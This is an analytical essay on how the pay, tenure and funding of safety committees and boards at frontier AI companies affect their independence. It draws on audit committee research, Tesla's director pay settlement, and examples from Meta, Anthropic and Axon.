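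A holding rule also differs from vesting, although companies often use both. A director already owns the shares covered by a holding rule and keeps them even if removed from the board, but would lose unvested shares. When Dina Powell McCormick resigned from Meta's board in December 2025, the company canceled 2,037 unvested RSUs, worth about $1.34 million at the year-end price. Meta does not attribute the resignation to any dispute, but a new director considering resigning in protest over a model would face a similar loss.

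When a Meta director loses their seat at an annual meeting, that year's regular grant still vests, but the $1 million joining grant has no such protection. If a safety overseer must have shares, it would be better if they vested immediately but could not be sold for a long time.

### Deferred cash that an overseer can lose

Deferred cash can give an overseer something to lose from a failure without giving them a stake in the share price. A company might pay half of a $100,000 annual fee at once and hold the other half in an account for five years. The overseer would forfeit the money in the account if a serious failure came to light. After five years, they would have $250,000 at risk.

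Forfeiture gives overseers only a weak incentive to be cautious. If a hasty release raises the chance of forfeiting $250,000 by two percentage points, the expected cost of approving it is only $5,000. This discourages approval, but the $300,000 from the share example would far outweigh it, so adding forfeiture changes very little if the company still pays mostly in stock. The penalty is also capped, like a shareholder's loss, so an overseer forfeits the same $250,000 for a billion-dollar accident as for a far worse one.

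Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure and whose fault it was. If management decides, it can threaten the savings of any overseer who annoys it. An outside arbitrator would be safer, but would still have to decide whether to penalize members who voted against the release. Taking their money seems unfair, but sparing them all would encourage members to object for the record whenever they expected to be outvoted.

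Overseers with no share in the profits and $250,000 to protect may also become too cautious, because they lose no money from a needless delay. Some people would welcome the extra caution. A more serious problem is that forfeiture gives overseers a reason to keep a failure quiet until the five years are up. It may be better to punish concealment rather than failure, so that overseers lose the money if they knew about a serious problem and neither acted on it nor reported it, but keep it if they made an honest decision that turned out badly.

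### Pay tied to safety measures

Tying pay to good safety results is harder for overseers than for executives, because overseers help decide what counts as a safety problem. Proxy Impact's proposal at Meta concerned executives, who control how the company builds its products and can be rewarded for building them more safely.

Suppose committee members receive a $50,000 bonus in any year with fewer than five serious incidents. By November there have been four, and the staff report another that could reasonably be classed as either serious or moderate. Each member will lose the bonus if the committee classes it as serious. The company could also reach the target by running fewer tests, which would find fewer incidents. A bonus of this kind can therefore reduce the number of serious incidents on record even as the models become more dangerous.

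A company can avoid some of this by measuring the work instead of the results. It could reward reporting incidents promptly, or completing every planned test before release. These measures are harder to fake, but a committee paid this way is tempted to do only what is on the checklist.

The conditions on Musk's award show that a board can tie a very large stock award to a goal other than profit, in this case a million people living on Mars. That goal is easy to verify. Safety is harder to verify because success means that something didn't happen, and luck can produce the same result. A committee that tolerates a 1% chance of catastrophe every year has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and it would then collect its bonuses for the whole decade.

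Instead of using a formula, a board could judge overall performance at the end of the year, as Meta does for its executives' bonuses, which have no fixed financial targets or weights. In 2025, Meta's compensation committee still took particular account of revenue when it set the payouts. Revenue is easy to measure, and a safety bonus based on general judgment could easily come to depend on whatever is easiest to measure too. Safety-linked pay is more promising for managers than for overseers, who should check the managers' numbers without earning anything from them.

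### Paying the safety committee differently

A company could keep paying most directors in shares and pay only its safety committee in cash. Companies already vary pay by committee. Meta's audit and privacy committee oversees, among other things, whether products that use generative AI comply with the rules. Its ordinary members receive an extra $20,000 a year and its chair $50,000, twice what the company pays for its other two standing committees. But Meta varies only the amount of cash, and members of that committee receive the same $375,000 in RSUs as nearly everyone else on the board.

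Changing the form of pay would be more useful, but it creates difficulties. A director who moves onto the safety committee after five years on the board would still hold five years' worth of shares, so the company would have to recruit new people or make existing directors sell. Cash can also end up being worth less than shares. Alphabet granted its directors stock units in July 2025, when the share price was about $180. By the following March, when Hennessy sold shares at $303, a standard grant had gained about $250,000 on paper. Safety committee members paid in cash would have missed the gain their colleagues made, and the best candidates might ask to serve on a different committee next time.

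If Anthropic paid the two members of its safety and risk committee in cash, the other directors would still have five of the seven votes if the full board had to decide on a release. Paying committee members in cash would make more difference at a company like OpenAI, whose Safety and Security Committee can halt a release itself.

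## What studies of stock-paid directors found

Nobody appears to have tested whether paying an AI safety committee in shares changes its decisions. Few such committees exist, and OpenAI's keeps its proceedings confidential. The closest evidence comes from audit committees, whose members face a similar choice when the outside auditor concludes that the company has overstated its profit and management disagrees. Siding with the auditor will probably lower the share price.

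### Experiments with directors' pay

An experiment can isolate the effect of pay because the researchers decide who gets which kind. In *Are Independent Audit Committee Members Objective?*, Magilke, Mayhew and Pike (2009) set up laboratory markets in which students played audit committee members and could favor accurate or slanted financial reports. They compared three pay schemes: one with no stake in the share price, one with a bonus tied to the wealth of the company's current shareholders, and one with a bonus tied to the wealth of its future shareholders.

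Members with no stake were the most objective. Those with a bonus tied to current shareholders preferred aggressive reports, which make a company look better than it is and let those shareholders sell at a higher price. Those with a bonus tied to future shareholders preferred overly pessimistic reports, which let those shareholders buy at a lower price.

This complicates the case for making directors hold their shares for years. Tying members' pay to the future reversed their bias instead of making them objective. Their gloomier bias doesn't show that such pay would help a safety committee, because they hadn't become more careful about risk. They were helping future buyers get a low price, whereas a director with locked-up shares wants a high price when the lock-up ends.

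Magilke and colleagues also point out that the rules on auditor independence bar auditors from owning stock in a client, yet it is considered good practice for members of the committee that hires and oversees the auditor to own stock in the company.

Students don't have a director's experience or a director's reputation to lose. In *Audit Committee Compensation, Fairness, and the Resolution of Accounting Disagreements*, Bierstaker and colleagues (2012) tested 56 experienced audit committee members from public companies and got a different result. Each member considered a dispute in which the auditor wanted to adjust the accounts and management didn't. The researchers varied whether the committee's pay was cash only, cash with short-term options, or cash with long-term options. Members were more likely to support the auditor when the pay included long-term options.

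So equity pay doesn't always make directors side with management. But in this experiment, long-term options influenced members only through their sense of what was fair to shareholders. In an accounting dispute, that sense of fairness leads to the right answer because shareholders are entitled to accurate accounts. A safety committee member who thinks the same way might decide that holding back a profitable model would be unfair to shareholders.

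Secrecy may also worsen the effect of shares. *'No' to stock-based compensation for directors* (Jain, Adegbite and Nguyen, 2026) cites a 2013 finding by Rose and colleagues that directors who owned stock were more likely to accept aggressive reporting when the board's discussions were less transparent. Safety committees have good reasons for confidentiality, since their papers may describe security flaws or unreleased products. A company that pays such a committee in shares could still publish the committee's votes and reasons some months later.

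### Options, restatements and fraud

In *Audit Committee Incentive Compensation and Accounting Restatements*, Archambeault, DeZoort and Hermanson (2008) looked for signs of weak oversight at real companies. They compared 153 companies that had restated their accounts, meaning they had corrected published accounts because of error or fraud, with 153 that had not. They expected restatements to be more common where audit committees received short-term options and less common where they received long-term ones, but restatements were more common with both. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment on real committee members, in which long-term options seemed to help.

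Boumosleh (2009), in *Director compensation and the reliability of accounting information*, used a less direct measure, total accruals, which are the part of a company's profit that it has recorded but not yet received in cash. Managers have some discretion over accruals, so high accruals can be a sign that managers are overstating profit. Accruals were higher at companies that paid directors in options, and Boumosleh concluded that options tend to align directors with managers.

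Campbell, Hansen and colleagues (2015) studied how often companies met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had strengthened audit committees. Some companies do this honestly, but managers who are slightly short of a forecast have a reason to manipulate earnings to reach it. Companies whose audit committee members held an average amount of options they could already exercise were 10% more likely to meet or just beat the forecast. The figure was 17.8% at companies with high growth opportunities, which is probably the better guide to a frontier AI company, where a disappointing quarter can badly damage the share price.

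*Is compensating audit committee members with stock options associated with the likelihood...* (Cullinan, Du and Jiang, 2010) examined internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its accounts accurate. In data from 2004 and 2005, companies that paid their audit committees in stock and options were significantly more likely to report a weakness in those controls.

The most recent of these studies is the most useful for judging independent directors because it separates them from executives. Jain and colleagues matched each of 354 US companies that shareholders sued over misleading financial information between 2005 and 2019 with a company of similar size in the same industry. They left out lawsuits that courts dismissed, but companies often settle to avoid a trial, so some of the companies they count as fraudulent may have done nothing wrong. The table shows how much of the directors'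 pay came as stock or options in the year before the alleged fraud began.

| Directors | Companies accused of fraud | Matched companies |
|---|---|---|
| All directors | 50.1% | 46.4% |
| Executive directors | 45.9% | 42.1% |
| Independent directors | 54.3% | 51.4% |

The differences are small. After allowing for other features of the companies, the link between stock pay and fraud for all directors together was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that if there were no link, chance alone would produce one at least this strong about one time in ten. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that the odds of fraud are about twice as high at a company that pays its directors entirely in stock as at one that pays them no stock. Raising the stock portion from 46% to 50% would increase the odds by only about 3%.

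Executive directors accounted for the link between stock pay and fraud. The link was not significant for independent directors, and neither was the link between fraud and the percentage of the company that directors owned. The paper's title, a "no" to stock pay for directors, is therefore stronger than its results support for independent directors, the kind who would sit on a safety committee. The paper also describes earlier research on directors' pay and corporate wrongdoing as inconclusive, including Persons (2012), a study of US fraud from 1999 to 2003.

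The evidence on cash is mixed too. Alkebsee, Tian and colleagues (2022) found less fraud at Chinese companies that paid their independent directors more cash, but Jain and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Ye that linked independent directors' cash pay to more earnings manipulation.

### Evidence in favor of share ownership

Some researchers have found that companies do better when outside directors have a financial stake in them. In *The Impact of Stock-Option Compensation for Outside Directors on Firm Value*, Fich and Shivdasani (2005) studied Fortune 1000 companies that adopted option plans for outside directors between 1997 and 1999. Companies with the plans were more profitable and had a higher market value relative to the book value of their assets. When a company adopted a plan, its share price rose more than wider market movements would explain, and analysts raised their profit forecasts.

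Investors also seemed to think better of directors who would receive options. When a company without an option plan appointed an outside director, its share price fell on average, but at companies with a plan the price hardly moved. Fich and Shivdasani concluded that the plans align outside directors' interests with those of shareholders and so make the company more valuable.

This is good evidence that shareholders like option plans, but weaker evidence about whether directors with options are honest or careful. The stock market boomed from 1997 to 1999, and several companies that investors admired at the time later turned out to have false accounts. Market value is an even worse measure of a safety committee's work, because a negligent committee could raise it by approving models too early.

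*Director Ownership, Corporate Performance, and Management Turnover* (Bhagat, Carey and Elson, 1999) used a measure closer to an overseer's work. It found that poorly performing companies were more likely to replace their chief executive when outside directors owned more stock. But these directors had a financial reason to act, because the chief executive was losing them money. An executive who wants to release a lucrative AI model too early would be making money for directors who own stock, at least at first.

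Some of the favorable evidence concerns the quality of accounts. Beasley found that fraud was less likely where outside directors owned more of the company, according to a summary by Wang and colleagues. *Audit Committee Composition and Effectiveness* (Malik, 2014) describes two studies that used post-Sarbanes-Oxley data. Dey and Liu found that the quality of financial reporting rose as audit committees received more stock-based pay. MacGregor found that shareholdings seemed to make audit committees more effective overall, though the effect depended on the chief executive's own equity incentives and on how many high-risk assets the company held.

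The type of equity may explain some of the disagreement. Most of the unfavorable results on audit committees concern options, while Beasley, Bhagat and MacGregor studied shareholdings. This would fit the theory, since options reward risk in a way that shares don't. But Fich and Shivdasani found benefits from options, and Jain and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Kim and co-authors that linked paying directors in ordinary stock to more violations of SEC rules. The case against options is therefore stronger than the case against shares, but neither is settled.

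### Companies choose pay and directors together

The main weakness of the statistical studies is that nobody assigned the pay at random. Young companies often pay in options because they are short of cash. They also tend to have inexperienced finance staff and unusual products, which make accounting mistakes more likely. Option pay can therefore be correlated with accounting mistakes even if it doesn't cause them.

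Suppose there are 100 young companies, of which 20% restate their accounts, and 100 mature ones, of which 5% do. Options have no effect on anyone's judgment, but 80 of the young companies pay their audit committees in options and only 20 of the mature ones do. The expected number of restatements is then:

*With options: (80 × 20%) + (20 × 5%) = 17 out of 100*

*Without options: (20 × 20%) + (80 × 5%) = 8 out of 100*

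A researcher who ignored the companies' ages would find twice as many restatements where committees had options, and might blame the options.

Matching each company with a similar one, as Archambeault and Jain did, removes part of this problem. But researchers can match only on what they can measure, such as size and industry, and they can't easily measure how honest the chief executive is or whether the board wanted directors who would ask awkward questions. Directors also choose which boards to join. Someone who accepts a seat that pays mostly in options may already be more optimistic about the company than someone who insists on cash.

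The favorable studies have the same weakness. *Non-Management Director Options, Board Characteristics, and Future Firm Investments and Performance*, which covers more than 5,200 observations from 1997 to 2002, presents evidence that boards deliberately set directors' pay to suit the problems their company faces. If so, companies with option plans differ from others in ways that could affect their results. Fich and Shivdasani tried to correct for this with statistical models that account for lasting differences between companies and for each company's choice of whether to adopt a plan. Such corrections help, but they may still miss a change made at the same time as the plan, such as a new chief executive who introduces both the options and a better strategy.

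Another difficulty is that errors and control weaknesses count as failures only once somebody finds them. A diligent audit committee might uncover an old mistake that a negligent one would have left undiscovered, and insist on a restatement. Malik describes research in which companies whose audit committees met more often also disclosed more control weaknesses, perhaps because the committees were responding to problems they had found. Some of the apparent harm from options could therefore reflect good oversight, though this is a less likely explanation for the lawsuits and the suspicious success in meeting forecasts.

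The evidence and theory together are strong enough to rule out stock options for a safety committee, since a company gives up little by paying its members another way. They give weaker support to a ban on ordinary shares, and such a ban could drive away good candidates. Malik finds broad support in the research for independent and expert audit committees, but much less agreement about how to pay them. A cash-only rule would probably do more harm than good if it left a safety committee without anyone who could tell a weak test from a strong one.

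### From accounts to catastrophic risk

Audit committees are convenient to study because their mistakes often come to light. Archambeault and colleagues used restatements as their measure partly because a restatement is relatively objective evidence that financial reporting has failed. An overstated profit usually becomes apparent when customers don't pay or the company runs out of cash. By contrast, a safety committee may never learn whether the chance of catastrophe it accepted was one in a hundred or one in a million.

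This makes it practically impossible to repeat the statistical studies with safety committees. Suppose committees paid in cash approve releases with an average 1% chance of a serious accident, and committees paid in shares accept 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 2,300 releases approved by each kind of committee. Researchers could count smaller incidents instead, but a committee that is good at preventing these may not be good at preventing a catastrophe.

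Later checks also discipline audit committee members. Malik cites Srinivasan's finding that after a restatement, members seldom suffer much from lawsuits or SEC action, but their prospects in the market for directors are significantly worse. Other researchers disagree about the size of the damage to their reputations, but the threat gives a member with shares some reason to resist inflated accounts. A safety overseer whose bad judgment will probably never come to light has less to fear, so shares might bias safety decisions more than accounting ones.

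Concern for reputation can also weaken oversight, and paying directors in cash does not solve that problem. In an experiment by Hunton and Rose, directors who sat on several boards were less willing to accept an auditor's recommendation to restate the accounts, because they worried that a restatement would harm their reputations. A safety committee that has approved a model may be similarly reluctant to admit six months later that the company should withdraw it.

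Audit committees also have more to rely on, because auditors apply detailed standards and an outside firm has usually taken a position before the committee has to decide. Safety committees have no comparable agreed rules for how much risk is acceptable. When test results are ambiguous, a member with a financial interest can more easily find an honest-sounding reason to approve.

Accounting studies could overstate the effect of money on safety decisions, because the stakes in safety are far higher. A director who would let a doubtful revenue figure pass might well refuse to risk other people's lives, however many shares they owned.

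The favorable findings apply less well to overseers of AI companies than the unfavorable ones do. Shares seem to help most when better oversight also makes the company more valuable, as when a board replaces a poor chief executive, but a safety committee matters most when caution costs shareholders money. Magilke and colleagues' finding that members favored whoever their bonus depended on is more relevant, but it doesn't show how many shares are too many.

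An experiment could come closer to answering that without a real accident. Researchers could give experienced directors the same invented file of ambiguous test results, vary the form and amount of their pay, and ask whether they would delay the release. They could also vary who would bear the cost of an accident, to see whether directors with shares are careful only when shareholders would pay for it. The study might not need many participants, since Bierstaker and colleagues needed only 56 directors for their experiment. It would probably understate the effect of money, because directors who know the model is imaginary may behave better than they would in a real meeting.

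## How much to pay

A company that pays its safety committee mostly in cash, with no stock options, still has to decide how much to pay. A low fee limits who will serve and how much time they give, but members who receive a high fee risk losing a large income if they displease the company.

Employers sometimes pay more than the going rate so that workers will try harder for fear of losing the job. Economists call this an efficiency wage. It works when whoever can dismiss the worker wants the work done well. A generous fee could make an overseer more diligent if the person who can end the appointment wants strict oversight, but more compliant if that person wants the model released.

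### What overseers earn for their time

In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outside experts to advise it on difficult questions about AI, such as facial recognition. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) reports that the council planned to meet four times a year. Google does not appear to have published any fee for the members. The council lasted about a week. After employees petitioned against two of the appointments and one member resigned in protest, Google announced in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that it was "going back to the drawing board". Any fee would have ended for all the members at once, because Google could close the council whenever it liked.

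Axon paid the members of its AI ethics board $5,000 a year, another $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and travel expenses. The board explained in its first report that it would advise the company but not formally approve products. Nine of the eleven members resigned in 2022 over the Taser-equipped drones. With two official meetings a year, each gave up about $15,000 a year. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had joined because they believed they could influence the company. They might have resigned from a better-paid board too, but the low fee meant that leaving cost them little.

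Meta's Oversight Board pays much more, though it is unclear how many hours its members work. Business Insider, citing Kate Klonick's reporting in The New Yorker, reported that members receive "six-figure salaries" for about 15 hours a week. But Broadband Breakfast reported that Facebook expected 15 to 20 hours a month, and that one member, Michael McConnell, doubted the work would take even that long. The monthly figure seems to be the earlier of the two, so the job may have grown. If the pay is $100,000, the lowest six-figure salary, members earn about $128 an hour at 15 hours a week, or more than $400 an hour at 15 to 20 hours a month.

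Directors of large US companies earned an average of $336,352 in 2024, according to Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 500 Director Compensation* (2025). The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Director Compensation Is Up, But Not For Leadership Roles* reports a median of $342,000 at the 100 largest companies, with shares making up 65% of pay on average. ExecSignals' *Board Hiring Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that the work takes 230 to 250 hours a year. ExecSignals is a commercial site and its figure is only a rough guide, but even at 300 hours, the average director would earn about $1,100 an hour.

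| Overseers | Yearly pay | Time | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2019 council | No published figure | Four meetings planned | Unknown |
| Axon's ethics board | $15,000 | Two meetings, plus informal contact | $150 to $250, if the work took 60 to 100 hours |
| Meta's Oversight Board | At least $100,000 | 15 hours a week, or 15 to 20 a month | At least $128, or at least $417 |
| S&P 500 directors | $336,352 | 230 to 250 hours a year | $1,345 to $1,462 |

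A frontier AI company is likely to look at the bottom row when it sets its safety committee's fee, because it competes with other companies for those directors. The other companies mostly want chief executives and finance experts, whose time is very expensive. An AI company that mainly needs people who can interpret safety tests may be able to pay less.

### When unpaid service is enough

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier argue that paying nothing, or only expenses, is reasonable for part-time or light-touch boards, but that full-time boards have to pay because qualified members would otherwise be extremely difficult to find. They count Axon's payments as an example of covering expenses, though $15,000 plus travel seems closer to a small fee.

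Schuett and colleagues' advice on pay depends on how much work the board has to do. They describe three levels of commitment: about 40 hours a week, 15 to 20 hours a week, and an hour or two a week or as needed. More time matters most when cases are complex and the stakes are high, as when a board helps assess a model's risks before release. But qualified people are scarce and usually have other work, so few will accept a full-time post, and hiring several of them is expensive. None of the outside boards they examined seemed to require full-time work.

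If a safety committee reviews six releases a year, and each member spends 50 hours on each release and another 100 on general supervision, each member works 400 hours a year, or about one working day a week. A professor who earns $200,000 for 2,000 hours of work makes $100 an hour, so 400 hours are worth $40,000. For an AI researcher who earns $1 million, the same time is worth $200,000. Some people would do the work unpaid because they think it is important, but a company that relies on this will tend to get far fewer hours than they promised, and it can hardly demand more when it is not paying them.

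Small payments can influence even well-off directors. In *Do Directors Perform for Pay?* (2008), Adams and Ferreira studied directors of listed US companies from 1996 to 2003. Companies had to disclose which directors had attended fewer than 75% of meetings, and directors were less likely to fall below that threshold where the fee for attending a meeting was higher. The average fee was about $1,000, which most of these directors would hardly have noticed. Companies choose their own fees, so the ones that paid more may also have had stricter chairs, which could also explain the better attendance. Attendance is also a weak measure of oversight, because a director can come to every meeting without reading the board papers.

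If management decides when a safety committee meets, meeting fees also let it control how much the members earn. At Axon, two-thirds of a member's pay depended on two meetings taking place. Much of the useful work on a release also happens outside meetings, when members read test results or question the engineers who ran the tests. A fixed retainer with a daily rate for unusually heavy reviews would fit this work better, as long as the committee's chair could approve the extra days. Members could then earn more by asking for another round of tests, but the extra few thousand dollars would be only a small incentive to do so.

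### Fee dependence

Fee dependence is how much an overseer's income or wealth depends on keeping the post. Anthropic pays each of its trustees $400,000 a year. That fee would make up two-thirds of the total income of a professor who earns $200,000 from a university, but only 7% of the total income of an executive who earns $5 million from another company.

Now suppose that each has three years left to serve, and that voting against management would raise the chance of immediately losing the post by 20 percentage points. The expected cost of dissent, in lost fees, is then:

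*$400,000 × 3 × 20% = $240,000*

The pay is the same for both people, but it equals more than 14 months of the professor's university salary and less than three weeks of the executive's. If they lost the post, the professor would lose pay worth six years' salary and the executive about three months'.

Economists often assume that losing a given percentage of income hurts about as much whether a person is rich or poor. On that assumption, going from $600,000 a year to $200,000 would hurt the professor about 14 times as much as going from $5.4 million to $5 million would hurt the executive. The true ratio depends on how they live. Losing the fee would be easier for a professor who saves all of it than for one who has taken on a large mortgage, and people tend to get used to a high income after a few years.

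The table shows how the professor's position changes with the size of the fee, still assuming three years left and an added risk of 20 percentage points.

| Yearly fee | Share of the professor's income | Expected cost of dissent | Months of university salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 7% | $9,000 | 0.5 |
| $100,000 | 33% | $60,000 | 3.6 |
| $400,000 | 67% | $240,000 | 14.4 |

These sums slightly overstate the loss, because an overseer who leaves also gets the time back. If the professor could earn $100 an hour elsewhere in those 400 hours, losing a $400,000 post would cost $360,000 a year, and losing a $40,000 post would cost nothing. The pressure comes from the part of the fee that exceeds what the overseer could earn from other work in the same hours.

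This makes full-time service riskier than it looks. A professor who serves one day a week keeps the university job and can go back to living on $200,000. One who resigned to oversee an AI company full-time would depend on the fee for all their earnings. Universities could help by granting leave with a guaranteed right to return.

Job security matters as much as the amount. If dissenting raised the chance of losing the post by five percentage points instead of 20, a $400,000 fee would create an expected cost of $60,000, the same as a $100,000 fee at the higher risk. A company that wants to pay its overseers well should make them hard to remove. Where the appointment is less secure, $100,000 for 400 hours of work seems more defensible than $400,000. It pays the professor $250 an hour, and one dissenting vote would not put most of their income at risk.

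Nobody knows the real probabilities. An overseer who has seen a colleague leave after a disagreement may put the risk far above 20 points, even if the colleague left for other reasons.

### Would only rich people be independent?

One response to fee dependence is to appoint people who don't need the money. An overseer with $50 million can ignore a fee of almost any size and can resign without worrying about the lost income. That is an advantage, so it would be odd to reject such a person for being rich.

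But someone with $50 million rarely keeps it all in the bank. If the executive has $5 million in shares of the AI company, its suppliers and its big customers, and a delayed release would cut the value of those shares by an average of 5%, voting for the delay would cost the executive $250,000. That is slightly more than the professor's expected loss, and it is nearly certain, whereas the professor has a one-in-five chance of a larger loss. The executive would still feel the loss less than the professor would, though many rich people care a lot about the value of their investments.

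Directors who are paid nothing can still have a lot of money at stake, and Tesla's outside directors are an extreme case. None of the eight received any pay for 2025, according to the company's annual filing (Tesla, 2026). Yet Ira Ehrenpreis held shares worth about $385 million at the end of the year, and James Murdoch held about $357 million. A decision that lowered Tesla's share price by 1% would cost Ehrenpreis $3.8 million on paper, which is more than 11 years of average pay for an S&P 500 director. A third director, JB Straubel, owned no shares but runs Redwood, which bought about $12.9 million of scrap from Tesla that year.

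Choosing only rich people would also leave few candidates. Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026) shows that the usual pool is already narrow. Current or former chief executives made up 37% of new directors in 2026, up from 30% a year earlier, and people with financial backgrounds made up another 27%. Other senior company managers brought the total to 89%, leaving 11% for academics, former officials and everyone else. The average new director was 60 years old.

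Few wealthy people can tell whether a test for dangerous behavior was well designed. Those who can are mostly researchers, who often own shares in AI companies. Requiring overseers to be wealthy could therefore make it hard to find safety committee members who understand the models and don't own shares in the companies that build them.

Rich overseers may also value benefits other than money that the company can take away. A seat on the committee brings invitations, an early look at new technology and contact with powerful people. A retired executive might miss these more than an academic would miss the fee.

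A committee of both professors and executives seems better than a committee of only one or the other. A threat to the fee would worry the professor but not the executive, and a fall in technology shares would worry the executive more than a professor with a modest pension. Mixing only helps if members argue with each other, and it helps little at Anthropic, whose safety and risk committee has two members. Schuett and colleagues point out that a conflict of interest can have an outsized effect on a small board.

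### Very high pay as a warning sign

Directors who earn far more than the job seems to require may be too close to the chief executive. Brick, Palmon and Wald (2006), in *CEO Compensation, Director Compensation, and Firm Performance*, estimated how much companies would be expected to pay given features such as their size. Companies that paid their chief executives more than expected tended to overpay their directors too. Companies with excess pay went on to perform worse, which would be surprising if they had paid more only because they were hard to run and needed talented people in both jobs. Brick and colleagues concluded that the pattern was consistent with cronyism, in which directors and the chief executive are generous to each other.

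This gives outsiders a reason to look at the chief executive's pay and the overseers' pay together, though it doesn't prove that any particular well-paid board is too friendly with management. A frontier AI company that pays its chief executive an extraordinary sum and its overseers several times the usual rate should be able to explain both.

At Tesla, directors' pay rose to extraordinary levels largely because nobody changed it. In 2010, before the company listed its shares, the board adopted a policy that gave outside directors a fixed number of stock options and a tiny cash retainer. It amended the policy in 2012. According to the Police and Fire Retirement System of the City of Detroit's *Appellee's Omnibus Answering Brief* (2025), the board never again reviewed its pay or sought outside advice on it. Tesla's share price soared, so the same number of options became worth far more. The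 brief comes from the pension fund that sued the directors, and it gives these averages, based on the value of the options when Tesla granted them:

| Period | Average yearly pay of Tesla's outside directors |
|---|---|
| 2010 to 2014 | Between $148,000 and $455,000, leaving out one award of $7.2 million |
| 2017 | $1.53 million |
| 2018 | $8.7 million |
| 2019 | $2.1 million |

The average S&P 500 director earned $298,981 in 2018, so Tesla's directors, at $8.7 million a year, earned about 29 times as much. If opposing the chief executive had raised a director's risk of losing the seat by 20 percentage points with three years left to serve, it would have cost the director $5.2 million in expectation. The pension fund also pointed out that most unaffiliated shareholders had rejected changes to the company's equity plan in 2014 and a new plan in 2019. Both proposals passed only because Elon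 Musk, the chief executive, voted his own shares in favor, so the directors owed their approval to the person they were supposed to oversee.

The fund sued in June 2020 on Tesla's behalf, arguing that the directors had overpaid themselves from 2017 to 2020. In 2021 the board stopped granting itself options, and in July 2023 the two sides settled without any admission of wrongdoing. The directors agreed to return options, cash or shares worth $735 million and to forgo three years of pay, which the fund valued at $184 million. Tesla also agreed to five years of governance reforms, including a rule that shareholders with no personal interest must approve outside directors' pay.

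Delaware's Court of Chancery approved the settlement in January 2025 and awarded the fund's lawyers $176 million. Tesla appealed the fee, and one shareholder objected to the settlement. On January 30, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the settlement but cut the fee to about $71 million. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Wins $100 Million Cut in Legal Fees in Board Pay Pact* (2026) explains that the lower court had wrongly included the returned options, worth about $458 million, when it calculated how much the lawyers had gained for Tesla. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the directors' pay had been excessive.

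During the appeal, Tesla argued for valuing the returned options at $19.9 million, their estimated cost when it granted them. By the settlement, they were worth 23 times as much. Companies usually report directors' stock pay at its value on the day of the grant, so anyone who relies on those reports can badly underestimate what a director has at stake a few years later.

A frontier AI company could easily repeat Tesla's mistake if it promised its directors a fixed number of shares or options, because its value may multiply within a few years. Alphabet and Meta avoid part of the problem by setting each year's stock award in dollars, so a higher share price means fewer new shares, but the shares a director already holds can still multiply in value. A cash fee for a safety committee doesn't rise with the share price, but someone should still check every few years that it matches the hours the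 members work.

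## Who sets and funds the fee, and what a dissenter can lose

Whoever reviews the fee gains some power over the committee. If the chief executive's staff review it, a committee that has just delayed a model's release will depend on them for its next raise.

Management can have similar power at several other points as money moves from the company to the overseer. Suppose four outside experts serve three-year terms on a safety committee. Each earns $100,000 a year, and they share a yearly budget of $2 million for staff and outside testers, so the committee costs the company $2.4 million a year.

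### Where management could apply pressure

Management could recommend freezing or cutting the fee after a difficult year, or be slow to pay what the company already owes. A member who waits five months for a payment may take the delay as a warning, even if it was an accident.

Removing an overseer is more convenient at the end of a term, because companies rarely have to explain why they didn't renew someone. Journalists will probably ask why a company fired a safety expert the week after a delay, but they probably won't if it waits until the term ends and thanks the expert for three years of service.

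The budget for staff and testers may be the easiest thing for management to cut. If management cuts it from $2 million to $500,000, every member still earns $100,000, but the committee has to rely mostly on the company's own account of its tests. Axon's ethics board got a lot of staff support from the Policing Project, which also ran its meetings, did research and drafted its reports, according to Schuett and colleagues.

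Schuett and colleagues warn that a board's independence could suffer if the company funds it directly, and they prefer an indirect route.

### Putting the money out of management's reach

Indirect payment usually goes through a trust. In the example, the company could pay $12 million, enough for five years, into a trust that it cannot revoke. Independent trustees would pay the members and their staff, so management could not hold up their pay. The company has to hand over the full amount at the start, because promising $2.4 million every January would give it a new chance to apply pressure each year.

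A single payment eventually runs out, and members will know when that is about to happen. The company could instead add another year's money each year, so that the trust always held at least four years' worth. If the company stopped, the committee could tell the public and keep working for four years. An endowment of $60 million would pay for this committee indefinitely if the trustees spent 4% of it a year.

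The trust's documents should also fix the fee for a member's whole term. Under the US Constitution, Congress may raise but not lower a federal judge's pay while the judge is in office, and it may not change a president's pay at all during a term. The rule for presidents suits a safety committee better, because the hope of a raise can influence a member as much as the fear of a cut. An automatic adjustment for inflation would do no harm.

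### Terms, removal and legal costs

Renewable terms give members a reason to please whoever decides on renewal. Suppose a member is near the end of a three-year term and has a 90% chance of a second one. If voting to delay a model cuts that chance to 50%, the expected cost of the vote is:

*$100,000 × 3 × 40% = $120,000*

A single, non-renewable six-year term gives the same length of service and removes the risk that a dissenter will be denied reappointment, though members may still think about their next job.

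A long term is of little use if the company can end it early. The committee's rules should therefore list the grounds for removal, such as taking bribes or repeatedly missing meetings, and someone outside management should decide whether they apply. If the company removes a member for any other reason, it should keep paying the member's fee until the term would have ended.

Guaranteed pay protects a committee member's income but doesn't prevent dismissal, so protecting members from dismissal matters more than guaranteeing their pay. A company that expected to earn $2 billion from an early release would readily pay four dismissed overseers $1.2 million.

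Overseers who resign in protest usually lose their pay, and a company can't easily compensate them without also rewarding members who quit out of boredom. A few months' pay for anyone who resigns and publishes their reasons might be a fair compromise.

Dissenters can also lose money to lawsuits. Shareholders might sue over a costly delay, or the company might sue a former member for revealing confidential test results. Even a member who won could easily spend more on lawyers than they had earned from the committee. Legal cover should continue after members leave, pay bills as they arrive, and come from money that management doesn't control.

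### How Meta funds its Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has many of these protections. In December 2019 the company, then called Facebook, announced a separate trust for the Board and committed $130 million to it. Brent Harris, the company's director of governance, expected the money to last about six years (*An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board*, 2019).

Meta pays the trust, and the trust funds a separate company that pays the Board's members and employs their staff. Under the Oversight Board's (2025) bylaws, Meta cannot take back money it has given to the trust, and the trustees may not interfere in content decisions.

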